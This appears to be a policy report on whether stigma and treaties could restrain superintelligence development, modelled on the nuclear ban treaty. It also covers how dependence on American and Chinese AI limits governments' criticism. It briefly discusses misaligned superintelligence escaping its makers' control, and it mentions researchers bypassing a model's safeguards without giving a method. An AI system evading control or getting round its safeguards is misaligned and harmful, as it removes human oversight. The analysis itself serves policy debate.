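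The companies trying to build superintelligence are easier to stigmatize than nuclear-armed states. Several say openly that it is their goal, and they depend on staff, investors and customers who can leave. Staff look like the most promising group to influence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom only some hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power. If a few dozen of these researchers came to think of the work as disgraceful, their employers would notice. Scher and colleagues also argue that most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed, so moving the work outside accepted norms could have a real effect.

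Pressure from investors is less likely to work. Textron could stop making cluster munitions because they were a small part of its business, but a company like OpenAI depends on building the most capable model it can. Pressure from customers is somewhat more likely to work. Most would not give up a useful product over a danger they can't see, but a large buyer, such as a national health service, could refuse to sign contracts with any company that trains models above an agreed limit.

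Whether governments would listen depends on whether they think they could control a superintelligence. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, but a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would kill its owner too. If so, critics could appeal to Washington's interest in its own survival and would not have to make it care about foreign opinion. Superintelligence would then be much easier to stigmatize than the bomb. But a government that expects to keep control will hear the same argument as a request from weaker countries to give up a winning position. The case for stigma therefore depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled, a technical question that researchers disagree about and diplomats cannot settle.

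### How much time there would be

The humanitarian initiative took seven years from the 2010 NPT conference to produce a treaty text and nearly eleven to make it binding. At that pace, a campaign that started now would have a text in late 2033 and a treaty in force in 2037. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating its own research range from 2028 to 2033. Other forecasts would leave more time for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that gave an even chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they add that many now expect this within a decade.

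States can agree on a ban treaty quickly. They signed the landmine ban 14 months after Canada invited them to negotiate it. But stigma can take much longer to develop. The taboo on using nuclear weapons took well over a decade. Time is probably the condition on which superintelligence compares worst with nuclear weapons, because a norm against building superintelligence may form only after it has been built, while a late norm against possessing nuclear weapons can still put pressure on nuclear powers to disarm.

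### What members could no longer host or supply

The nuclear ban's clauses on assistance and stationing were its main way of affecting states that didn't join. An AI treaty could copy them by forbidding members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to develop superintelligence, or to allow such work anywhere under their control. MIRI's draft uses some of the same verbs for prohibited research, and lists "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" among the forbidden kinds of help. If members set a training limit like MIRI's, the clauses might work as follows.

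| Kind of help | Forbidden | Probably still legal |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Land, power or computers for training above the limit | Running existing models under inspection |
| Chips | Selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a forbidden project | Ordinary phone and computer chips |
| Training data | Licensing text, code or records for a forbidden model | Scans for a system that reads X-rays |
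| Staff | Sending, teaching or supervising its researchers | Work on specialised AI |
| Investment | State loans, tax breaks or large stakes that finance it | Small shareholdings, though members would argue about them |

Data, which is not on MIRI's list, would be the hardest to control because anyone can copy what is already public. The nuclear negotiators did not settle whether a general ban on assistance covers banks, and trying to control investment would reopen that argument.

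Suppose Ireland, a party to the nuclear ban, joined such a treaty while an American company was running a data centre there with 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would need less than three hours, so the company could start and finish a training run of that size between monthly inspections. The Irish government would need continuous monitoring, for which MIRI suggests resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and spot checks that rerun the work the company says it did. The government could also require slow connections between chips, which would make training very difficult but still let the company answer users' questions.

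The company could then keep serving Irish and European customers, but it could not train a model in Ireland that exceeded the limit, even if every engineer and every line of code were American. The nuclear ban's clause on stationing works the same way.

It would be harder to judge a case where the company trained its next model in Texas and used the Irish computers to generate practice problems for it, or to run AI agents that write its training code. Ireland would be helping the project even though no training happened there. MIRI's draft concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption already looks outdated, as Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering. A hosting clause written today would have to cover what the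 computers are used for, which is more intrusive to check and easier to dispute.

The company could also leave. An American bomb moved out of Volkel would lose some military value because it would be further from its targets, but a training run works equally well in any country with enough electricity. Ireland would lose jobs and tax revenue while the project went on elsewhere. The clause would hurt the project only if many hosts adopted it together.

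### An agreement without the superpowers

The middle-power agreement is meant to solve this problem of numbers. Its designers argue that countries unable to compete in a race to superintelligence have little choice but to ally with a superpower and hope it wins, keeps control of its AI and then respects their sovereignty. They call this the "Vassal's Wager" and think most middle powers would do better to stop the race.

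Members would accept inspections and research limits like those in MIRI's draft. Towards everyone else, they would act in stages:

- They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.
- If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in AI research, all members would tighten those controls together, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation.
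- In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

The coalition would tie each penalty to a particular red line in advance, so that a superpower would know what to expect and could not easily single out one member for revenge. As the coalition grew, staying outside it would become more damaging. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

The middle-power agreement goes well beyond stigma. Link and Phelan asked whether would-be stigmatizers control access to things the target needs. The nuclear ban's members mostly did not, and the middle-power agreement is an attempt to gain that control. Its red lines would still work partly as labels, since they would specify in advance which research marks a country as dangerous.

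The plan's sanctions would be least effective when they mattered most, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is a few years away might accept enormous losses to get it. Washington could also weaken the coalition by threatening or rewarding members one at a time. One of the designers has conceded that the first version did not deal with this, and suggested heavy penalties for members that defect. These might hold the coalition together, but they would also discourage states from joining.

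The two agreements also require more of their members than a TPNW-style treaty would. Ratifying the nuclear ban required almost nothing of most members, but a member of this coalition might have to stop buying the American AI services that its hospitals and banks use.

### Self-defence against research

The most radical part of the middle-power agreement is its claim that sufficiently dangerous AI research is an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack". A similar clause in MIRI's draft would allow cyber sabotage, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

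Both ideas fit badly with the law they rely on. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but the usual test requires that the state have no time to deliberate and no other means of stopping the attack. Training a model inside one's own borders is not a use of force, and the company doing it intends no attack. A coalition cannot fix this by treaty, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

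Supporters can answer that lawyers developed these tests for armies, whose preparations neighbours can see. If superintelligence could kill everyone, and nobody could stop it once it existed, a country that waited for an attack would act too late. Some lawyers argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. But this argument requires strong evidence that a particular project is about to succeed and will be uncontrollable. Otherwise, any country could use it to justify bombing a rival's laboratories. Researchers can't yet measure how close a project is to succeeding or whether anyone could control the result.

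Scher and colleagues list precedents, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These are cases of powerful states attacking weaker ones, not of middle powers attacking a nuclear-armed state, and they do not show that the strikes were lawful. A threat by Canada or Brazil to disable data centres in Virginia or Guizhou would not be credible, and it would give the target an excuse to treat the coalition as an enemy.

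MIRI's clause does limit the attacking state, which must explain itself publicly, minimise harm to civilians, stop when the danger ends and take no territory. But the council that reviews whether an attack was justified initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so neither could be found at fault without its own agreement. *Article XII*, an earlier version of the clause, also required the council to report to a conference of all members, a safeguard the later text omits.

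The self-defence claim would probably hurt a campaign to stigmatize superintelligence projects. The ban treaty's members drew what authority they had from condemning all threats of mass violence. A coalition that threatened air strikes to enforce its norm would lose that source of authority and gain no military power.

### Would the nuclear ban's members be enough?

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Its designers chose a threshold high enough to put pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one. Two natural groups to test against it are the nuclear ban's 75 parties, by The Simons Foundation's count, and the 20 countries on the first list of signatories to Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier AI. Adding up United Nations population estimates and International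 Monetary Fund output estimates for 2025 gives approximate totals for each group.

| Group | People | Share of world | Output | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban parties (75) | 1.8 billion | 22% | $11 trillion | 9% |
| First signatories of the Call (20) | 0.5 billion | 6% | $18 trillion | 15% |
| Both groups together (92) | 2.2 billion | 27% | $27 trillion | 23% |

The ban treaty's parties would narrowly meet the population requirement, thanks to Indonesia, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Mexico, but would have less than half of the required economic output. Adjusting for local prices raises their share of output to about 14 per cent, still too low. If all 26 remaining signatories ratified, including Brazil, the share at market exchange rates would be about 12 per cent. To close the gap, the parties would need new members with roughly the combined output of Germany, Japan and Britain.

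The Call's first signatories fail both halves of the test, but the two groups together would pass. (Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa belong to both groups and are counted once in the total of 92.) The margin is thin, since without Germany the combined output falls to about 19 per cent. The groups have also wanted different things so far, as the first was willing to condemn the great powers while the second asked only for testing and oversight.

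Meeting the threshold would not guarantee leverage either. It is based on people and money, so a coalition could meet it without including any country that makes advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

### An agreement that starts with Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft assumes that leverage has to come from the two states that have most of it. Each member would promise not to develop superintelligence or permit its development within its borders, and the draft includes a system for checking that promise.

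Members would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to those facilities. Sales between members would normally be approved and sales to outsiders refused. A developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation required. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the training, and they could halt it if the results alarmed them.

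Research is harder to inspect than chips. The draft divides risky research into controlled research, which inspectors may review, and prohibited research. Verification would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, auditors placed in some organisations, and interviews with researchers. Members would offer whistleblowers asylum. Any member could request a surprise inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours if the governing council agreed.

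That council would at first have two seats, held by the United States and China, each with a veto. Other states could join the agreement and might later get seats. Every member state would have a representative in the division that sets research limits. A member could withdraw by citing its "supreme interests", the phrase that divided the nuclear negotiators, but only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters.

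MIRI modelled the opening article on the NPT, and the resulting treaty would have a similar hierarchy. An important difference is that the two powers at the top, the United States and China, would give up superintelligence themselves as well as denying it to others. Even so, governments that called the NPT "nuclear apartheid" are unlikely to welcome a council on which those two countries approve each other's inspections.

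Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to any of this, so they propose a series of smaller steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate limits on training while testing inspection methods together, and turn the results into an international agreement that other countries could join.

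Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Their argument assumes that both governments are rational and understand the dangers, including war and loss of control. If they are right, the two powers mainly lack assurance that the other will hold back, which inspectors can provide better than critics can. Condemnation from weaker states might help at an earlier stage, by convincing leaders that a race is dangerous.

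### How the superpowers would probably respond

Of the five ways to manage a stigma, the United States would most likely choose counter-stigmatization, as the nuclear powers did when they praised deterrence. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and everyone else. A government that talks like this would treat condemnation as proof that it is ahead. It would probably also use evasion, blaming China for the race. In 2024 a commission advising Congress had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first.

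China would probably combine rejection and evasion. It could say that its own AI is a shared good for humanity, as it told the Security Council in September, and that American "hegemony" is the real problem. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which would make it more believable than the United States if it denied doing so. As in 2016, it might abstain on a vote to open negotiations and leave the United States to oppose them. China would object more strongly to a treaty that restricted chip exports, since it would see this as an extension of American export controls. If China let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres, it would be genuinely accepting the ban, and this prediction would be wrong.

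Company leaders already deflect blame. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. Someone who says this has conceded that AI is dangerous and disputes only his own responsibility. Critics can then ask such leaders to support a treaty that would bind their competitors as well.

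### Slowing only the careful

The most serious objection is that stigma would slow down companies that worry about their reputation or whose staff have consciences, while a company that does not care would take the lead. MIRI acknowledges the same danger for its own agreement if only some countries adopt it. A few researchers moving to a country outside the agreement could give that country's projects a disproportionate boost. Companies would lose business to less careful rivals if their countries joined, so they would lobby their governments to stay out. The delay might also be short, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

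If a treaty stigmatized work on superintelligence, the employees most concerned about safety would probably be the first to resign. Executives who now publish warnings and let in outside evaluators might decide that openness only helps their critics. Governments could respond by moving projects into military programmes, where customers and investors have no influence.

MIRI replies that its agreement would restrain reckless developers whether or not they felt shame. They could not buy chips or rent computing power from members, the rules against assistance would still apply to researchers who went abroad, and countries that joined would get supervised access to computers. Former AI developers would be offered paid work on safer research, so a rogue project would have to offer higher pay to hire them. These are good answers for an agreement that includes the United States, China and the main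 chip suppliers, but they do little for a treaty that weaker states write alone, because countries outside it would still have most of the chips.

Supporters of such a treaty would need a different reply. They could aim the stigma at an act, such as training above a limit without inspection, and apply it equally to every developer. This would reward openness, since a company could avoid the stigma by accepting inspection and would attract more of it by refusing. But the rule would be less absolute than "never under any circumstances" and harder to express as a slogan.

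Others think confrontation is a mistake. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere must now build safety frameworks because the superpowers have chosen not to, and that they need to work closely with Silicon Valley to do it. If these governments stigmatize the companies, they could lose the access they need for testing. But they may not have to choose between stigma and access, because companies have more reason to accept inspection when the alternative is a campaign to ban what they do. Similarly, the United States started its partnership on verifying disarmament while pressure for the nuclear ban was growing.

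## Dependence on American and Chinese AI as a limit on criticism

A government that stigmatizes the companies trying to build superintelligence could lose more than access for safety testing. Most countries get their best AI from those companies. A country's health ministry may use an American model on American-owned computers to summarise patients' records, while the country relies on American forces for its defence. Criticism could put any of these at risk, or officials could fear that it might.

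### Five kinds of dependence

Dependence on models is the most visible kind. In 2025 American developers produced 50 notable models and Chinese developers 30, according to United Nations University. Poleg, using data from a public database of notable models, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train the most advanced ones. A provider can switch off a model within hours, and users notice at once.

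American companies run most cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power. Losing a cloud provider would do more damage than losing a model, because the provider's machines often also hold the customer's data and other software.

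The market for chips is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 per cent of AI computing capacity to Nvidia, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But a ban on chip sales works slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running.

Washington also offers financing. In July 2025 the White House announced what became the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to sell complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the groups that Washington selects can get financing support and preferential export licences, which could mean favourable terms for buyers. A country that accepted such financing would risk offending a lender as well as a supplier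 if it criticized American AI.

A government might also keep quiet about AI to preserve its military protection, a much older tie. The reported American warning to Sweden over the nuclear ban was about military cooperation, not trade or money.

### How dependence could keep a government quiet

The bluntest method is to threaten to cut off a service that a country already uses. This also hurts the supplier, because customers elsewhere will start looking for alternatives. Withholding the next model does the supplier less harm, because existing services continue and a government that waits longer than its neighbours can't easily prove it is being punished.

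A great power can also retaliate through trade. GPPi suggests that Washington might sell restricted AI only to countries that buy only American technology, or offer concessions on other issues to countries that choose American technology over Chinese or domestic products. A critic could get worse terms on both AI access and those other issues.

Often no threat is needed, because an official who expects trouble can cut a sentence from a speech before any foreign diplomat reads it. Such self-censorship leaves little evidence, so it is easy to overlook or exaggerate.

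A government may also stay quiet because its citizens like the product. If a model helps doctors find tumours, a health minister has an honest reason not to call its maker reckless. Campaigners would have to change that minister's mind about the danger, and protection against retaliation would not help them. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is quiet because it is satisfied or because it is afraid.

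### Cut-offs and conditions in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case began on 12 June 2026, when the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

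The directive made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan or Britain, as The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) points out. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is better at finding and exploiting software flaws, had already returned to a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

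Washington actually imposed this cutoff, but it did so because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not to punish criticism. The episode therefore shows that the United States can cut off its closest allies overnight, but gives little evidence of whether it would do so to silence them. The order also took the models away from American customers for more than two weeks, so using the same measure as a punishment would hurt the United States too. Blocking a single country would be easier and do much less harm at home.

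The table sorts this case and others by what the evidence supports. It draws on Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* and GPPi.

| Date | Case | Threat, act or inference |
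|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | US trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam include terms on critical minerals | Act, but any pressure over AI policy is inferred |
| April 2026 | Call for proposals bars Chinese open-weight models from American export packages | Act, but its use against critics is inferred |
| June 2026 | US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Act |
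| June 2026 | OpenAI, under government pressure, first releases GPT-5.6 only to users the government has vetted | Act |
| July 2026 | Commerce Department keeps the power to withdraw access again | Threat at most implied |
| July 2026 | White House is to approve which companies get new models | Planned act, reported from one source |

None of these was an open threat to cut off a government for criticising American AI. The critic treated most harshly was an American company, Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US government labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

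Allies still asked for controls on AI after the June cut-off. Canada and Germany signed Norway and Finland's Call three months later, and France hosted the Paris meeting in November. Losing access may have given them another reason to want international rules, but dependence might still help explain why the Call contained no accusations.

In July, European Union spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about getting access to Mythos, but that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", Axios reported. A country with a smaller market might find it harder to seek access while refusing to negotiate over its laws.

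### Three Pacific states and the nuclear ban

The nuclear record allows a partial test, because three Pacific states with similar ties to Washington took three different positions on the TPNW. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau each have a compact of free association with the United States. Under these agreements the United States provides aid, and it takes responsibility for their defence in return for military rights.

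The table uses the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Marshall Islands*, *Micronesia* and *Palau*. Micronesia had still not signed in January 2026, according to ICAN's *Report on The Federated States of Micronesia* (2026).

| State | 2017 negotiations | UN vote on the treaty | Status | What it would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | Voted for the text | Abstained (2024) | Not a party | American missile tests at Kwajalein |
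| Micronesia | Stayed away | Against (2023) | Not a party | Nothing |
| Palau | Voted for the text | For (2023) | Party | Nothing |

The cabinet of the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, approved the treaty in September 2017, but parliament never did. The draft resolution warned that joining "may have legal implications" for the compact, according to ICAN's *Marshall Islands*. APLN's *TPNW in the Pacific* (2023) reports that the government later said it had to consider its "mutual security relationships".

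*The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Compact* (2018), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that most of the Marshall Islands officials and residents whom its researchers met in March 2018 supported joining the ban treaty, but some worried about losing American aid. The country's compact with the United States requires it to avoid actions that Washington considers incompatible with American authority over defence. A related agreement could arguably let the United States withdraw its share of a trust fund that held about $300 million in 2016. The clinic concluded that the ban treaty and the compact were legally compatible and that the Marshall Islands could take a dispute over aid to arbitration.

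President Hilda Heine has given at least two reasons for staying out of the nuclear ban treaty, and both may be sincere. In March 2024 she said that it "does not go far enough" to deal with the effects of nuclear weapons. A year later she cited her country's "unique historical and geopolitical circumstances", according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands signs treaty banning nuclear weapons in the South Pacific*.

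The evidence here shows that people expected punishment, not that Washington threatened it. For landmines, there is evidence of an explicit warning. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Marshall Islands* (2019) cites a leaked American cable saying that US officials met all three governments on 2 December 1997 and told them that joining the Ottawa Convention "could conflict with defense provisions" of their compacts. The Marshall Islands signed two days later but had still not ratified in late 2019. Palau heard the same concerns, decided that there was no conflict and joined, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*.

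Palau did the same with the nuclear ban. It ratified the treaty in May 2018, according to ICAN, and suffered no obvious financial penalty. Washington later agreed to pay it $889 million over 20 years, more than double the amount first negotiated in 2020, according to the Marianas Business Journal. *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (Rostampour, 2023) reports that the Marshall Islands, which stayed out of the treaty, also got a new agreement, worth $2.3 billion over 20 years. The sums therefore don't show that either country was rewarded or punished for its choice.

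Micronesia's position is harder to explain, because it votes against the treaty even though it could join without changing anything it does. In 2009 one of its representatives said that the compact required it to clear strategic defence decisions with Washington before joining treaties, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. If its government still holds that view, officials' reading of the compact may matter as much as any pressure from Washington.

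The comparison suggests that dependence restricts what a state commits to more than what it says. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the United States, in an American court and at the World Court, for failing to pursue disarmament, and the Harvard clinic found that the country lost no significant aid as a result. But the Marshall Islands has not joined a treaty that would oblige it to stop the missile tests. A government that relies on American AI might likewise find it easier to denounce a superintelligence project than to close the data centre that serves the project.

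These three cases can't prove this, because the countries differ in other ways. Palau's 1981 constitution declared the country nuclear-free, and its voters failed to approve the compact in seven referendums, partly over American nuclear weapons, according to the World Factbook. That history could explain its ratification better than any judgement about aid. Washington may also have applied pressure that has not become public.

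### An AI provider compared with a nuclear umbrella

Citizens can go years without thinking about a nuclear umbrella, and its value depends on what an ally would do in a war. If a country lost a widely used AI model, by contrast, its firms would complain the same day. Anthropic wrote in June that it was having to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Access to AI is also easier to restrict in part than nuclear protection. A government can delay another country's access to one model, or exclude one ministry from it, and restore access later. An ally can't sensibly withdraw part of its nuclear protection for a few weeks, since any doubt about the rest could encourage an enemy. Threats to restrict AI can therefore be small, which makes them easier to believe. Losing access to AI would usually be much less serious than losing military protection, though the difference will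 shrink as armed forces come to rely on AI.

Private AI companies want foreign revenue, which gives their foreign customers an ally inside the supplying country. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June directive, but it complied the same day. After Donald Trump's tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there, according to RUSI. That promise offers some protection, but a court case could take months, and a hospital would need its records in the meantime.

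The biggest difference is that AI users can switch between several suppliers, whereas a state that leaves the American nuclear umbrella has few alternatives. While the EU waited for Mythos, it had access to an OpenAI model for cybersecurity. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June restriction was hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

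However, moving from one American company to another does not protect against an order that covers them all. Switching also takes preparation. The London think tank Chatham House warns that customers can become locked in gradually, through a provider's data formats, its software connections and the habits of trained staff.

### From Washington to Beijing?

Open-weight models seem to offer a way out, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. But the strongest of these models are Chinese. The Next Web reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark in July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, according to RUSI, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Download counts don't measure how many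 governments depend on these models.

Once a government has copied a model to its own machines, nobody can withdraw it. In this respect, a Chinese open-weight model gives Beijing less power than an American model on an American server gives Washington. If relations worsened, Beijing could stop releasing new models, but the government could keep using the one it had.

The protection therefore weakens with time. A country that wants to stay near the frontier needs each new version, so it has a reason not to antagonize the publisher. It also needs chips, which are mostly designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC. A government that replaced an American service with Qwen could end up depending on China for improvements and on the United States for hardware. That is less dangerous than depending on one country for both, but the government would have reason to avoid offending either power.

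GPPi expects Washington to try to persuade or coerce countries not to build on Chinese technology, as it did with mixed results over 5G telephone networks. Regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia give governments more control over languages and data. RUSI doubts that full independence is achievable, because such efforts usually need foreign components too.

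Open-weight models are another problem for a campaign against superintelligence. Countries that can't build frontier systems benefit when competition leads companies to release better models for free, so they might decline to condemn a Chinese project even if Beijing had never threatened them.

### What weaker states can withhold

The great powers depend on other countries too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia. No American AI project could expand for long if it lost access to either company. But this power is hard for the two governments to use. Taiwan has strong reasons not to quarrel with Washington because it faces possible conflict with China, and the Netherlands relies on American protection.

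Foreign buyers can also acquire this kind of asset. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep DeepMind a major strategic loss.

Minerals are spread more widely. The four Southeast Asian agreements of October 2025 show that the United States wants secure supplies. Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, also covers minerals. The EU and several European governments joined it in June 2026, the same month the United States cut them off from Anthropic's models. They might have asked for guaranteed access in return for joining, though nothing indicates whether they did.

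The United Arab Emirates got a better bargain because it had energy and land to offer. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre project, and got access to advanced models. The Marshall Islands also has a site that Washington values, Kwajalein, but it needs American money far more than the Emirates do. A country that hosts data centres has the most leverage before the company chooses a site and after the company has spent billions on buildings it can't move.

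The EU's main asset is its market. Its AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict the models' sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers can impose a direct financial loss on a company, which a UN declaration cannot. The law regulates how providers behave and does not forbid superintelligence, but it lets the EU control access to a market the companies need, which is the kind of control Link and Phelan ask about.

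Restricting a model would also take it away from Europeans, so the Commission could use this power most easily against a provider whose customers had good alternatives, and least easily against the company with the best model. A small state elsewhere could hardly make the same threat alone, but a regional market might.

### Bargaining for influence or building a fallback

One strategy is to stay close to a great power and demand something in return for cooperating. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. It recommends that allies host data centres, invest in AI companies and support American foreign policy in exchange for guaranteed access, and that they be willing to sell their chips and equipment to China if Washington refuses. It also proposes that allies demand a superintelligence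 designed to refuse any order to crush them.

This strategy has advantages. An ally inside the system can learn what companies are building and may influence the rules before a model is released. It can also criticise, within limits. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control despite its close partnership with American companies. Its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

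However, the allies would gain their influence by helping the project they want to restrain. Every data centre they host could speed up the race, and Forethought expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead. A country that American troops defend may not be believed if it threatens to turn to China. June's directive also showed that long-standing allies had no guarantee of access, though a written agreement might have given them one.

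The other strategy is to pool resources so that states risk less by criticizing. Chatham House suggests joint funds for data centres, common purchasing rules and shared research, and cites Airbus as an example of European governments jointly building what none could have built alone. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model for sharing infrastructure and overseeing dangerous technology. If members buy together and help each other during a cut-off, a great power will find it harder to single one out.

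But sharing is slow and expensive, and members have to agree on who pays and who gets the computers. Chatham House expects that the EU will not lead at the frontier even with pooled resources, and its member states still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. If a joint laboratory did catch up, its owners would be competing in the race they wanted to condemn.

To be able to criticize, though, a country only needs to keep its hospitals, banks and ministries working if a supplier leaves, not to match OpenAI. Older open-weight models running on computers inside the country could do much of this, especially if the government has already tested them and trained its staff. Chatham House also recommends setting up reserve funds and agreements with alternative suppliers before any crisis. These measures would cost far less than a frontier laboratory, and a government could take them while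 still bargaining with Washington for access to the newest models.
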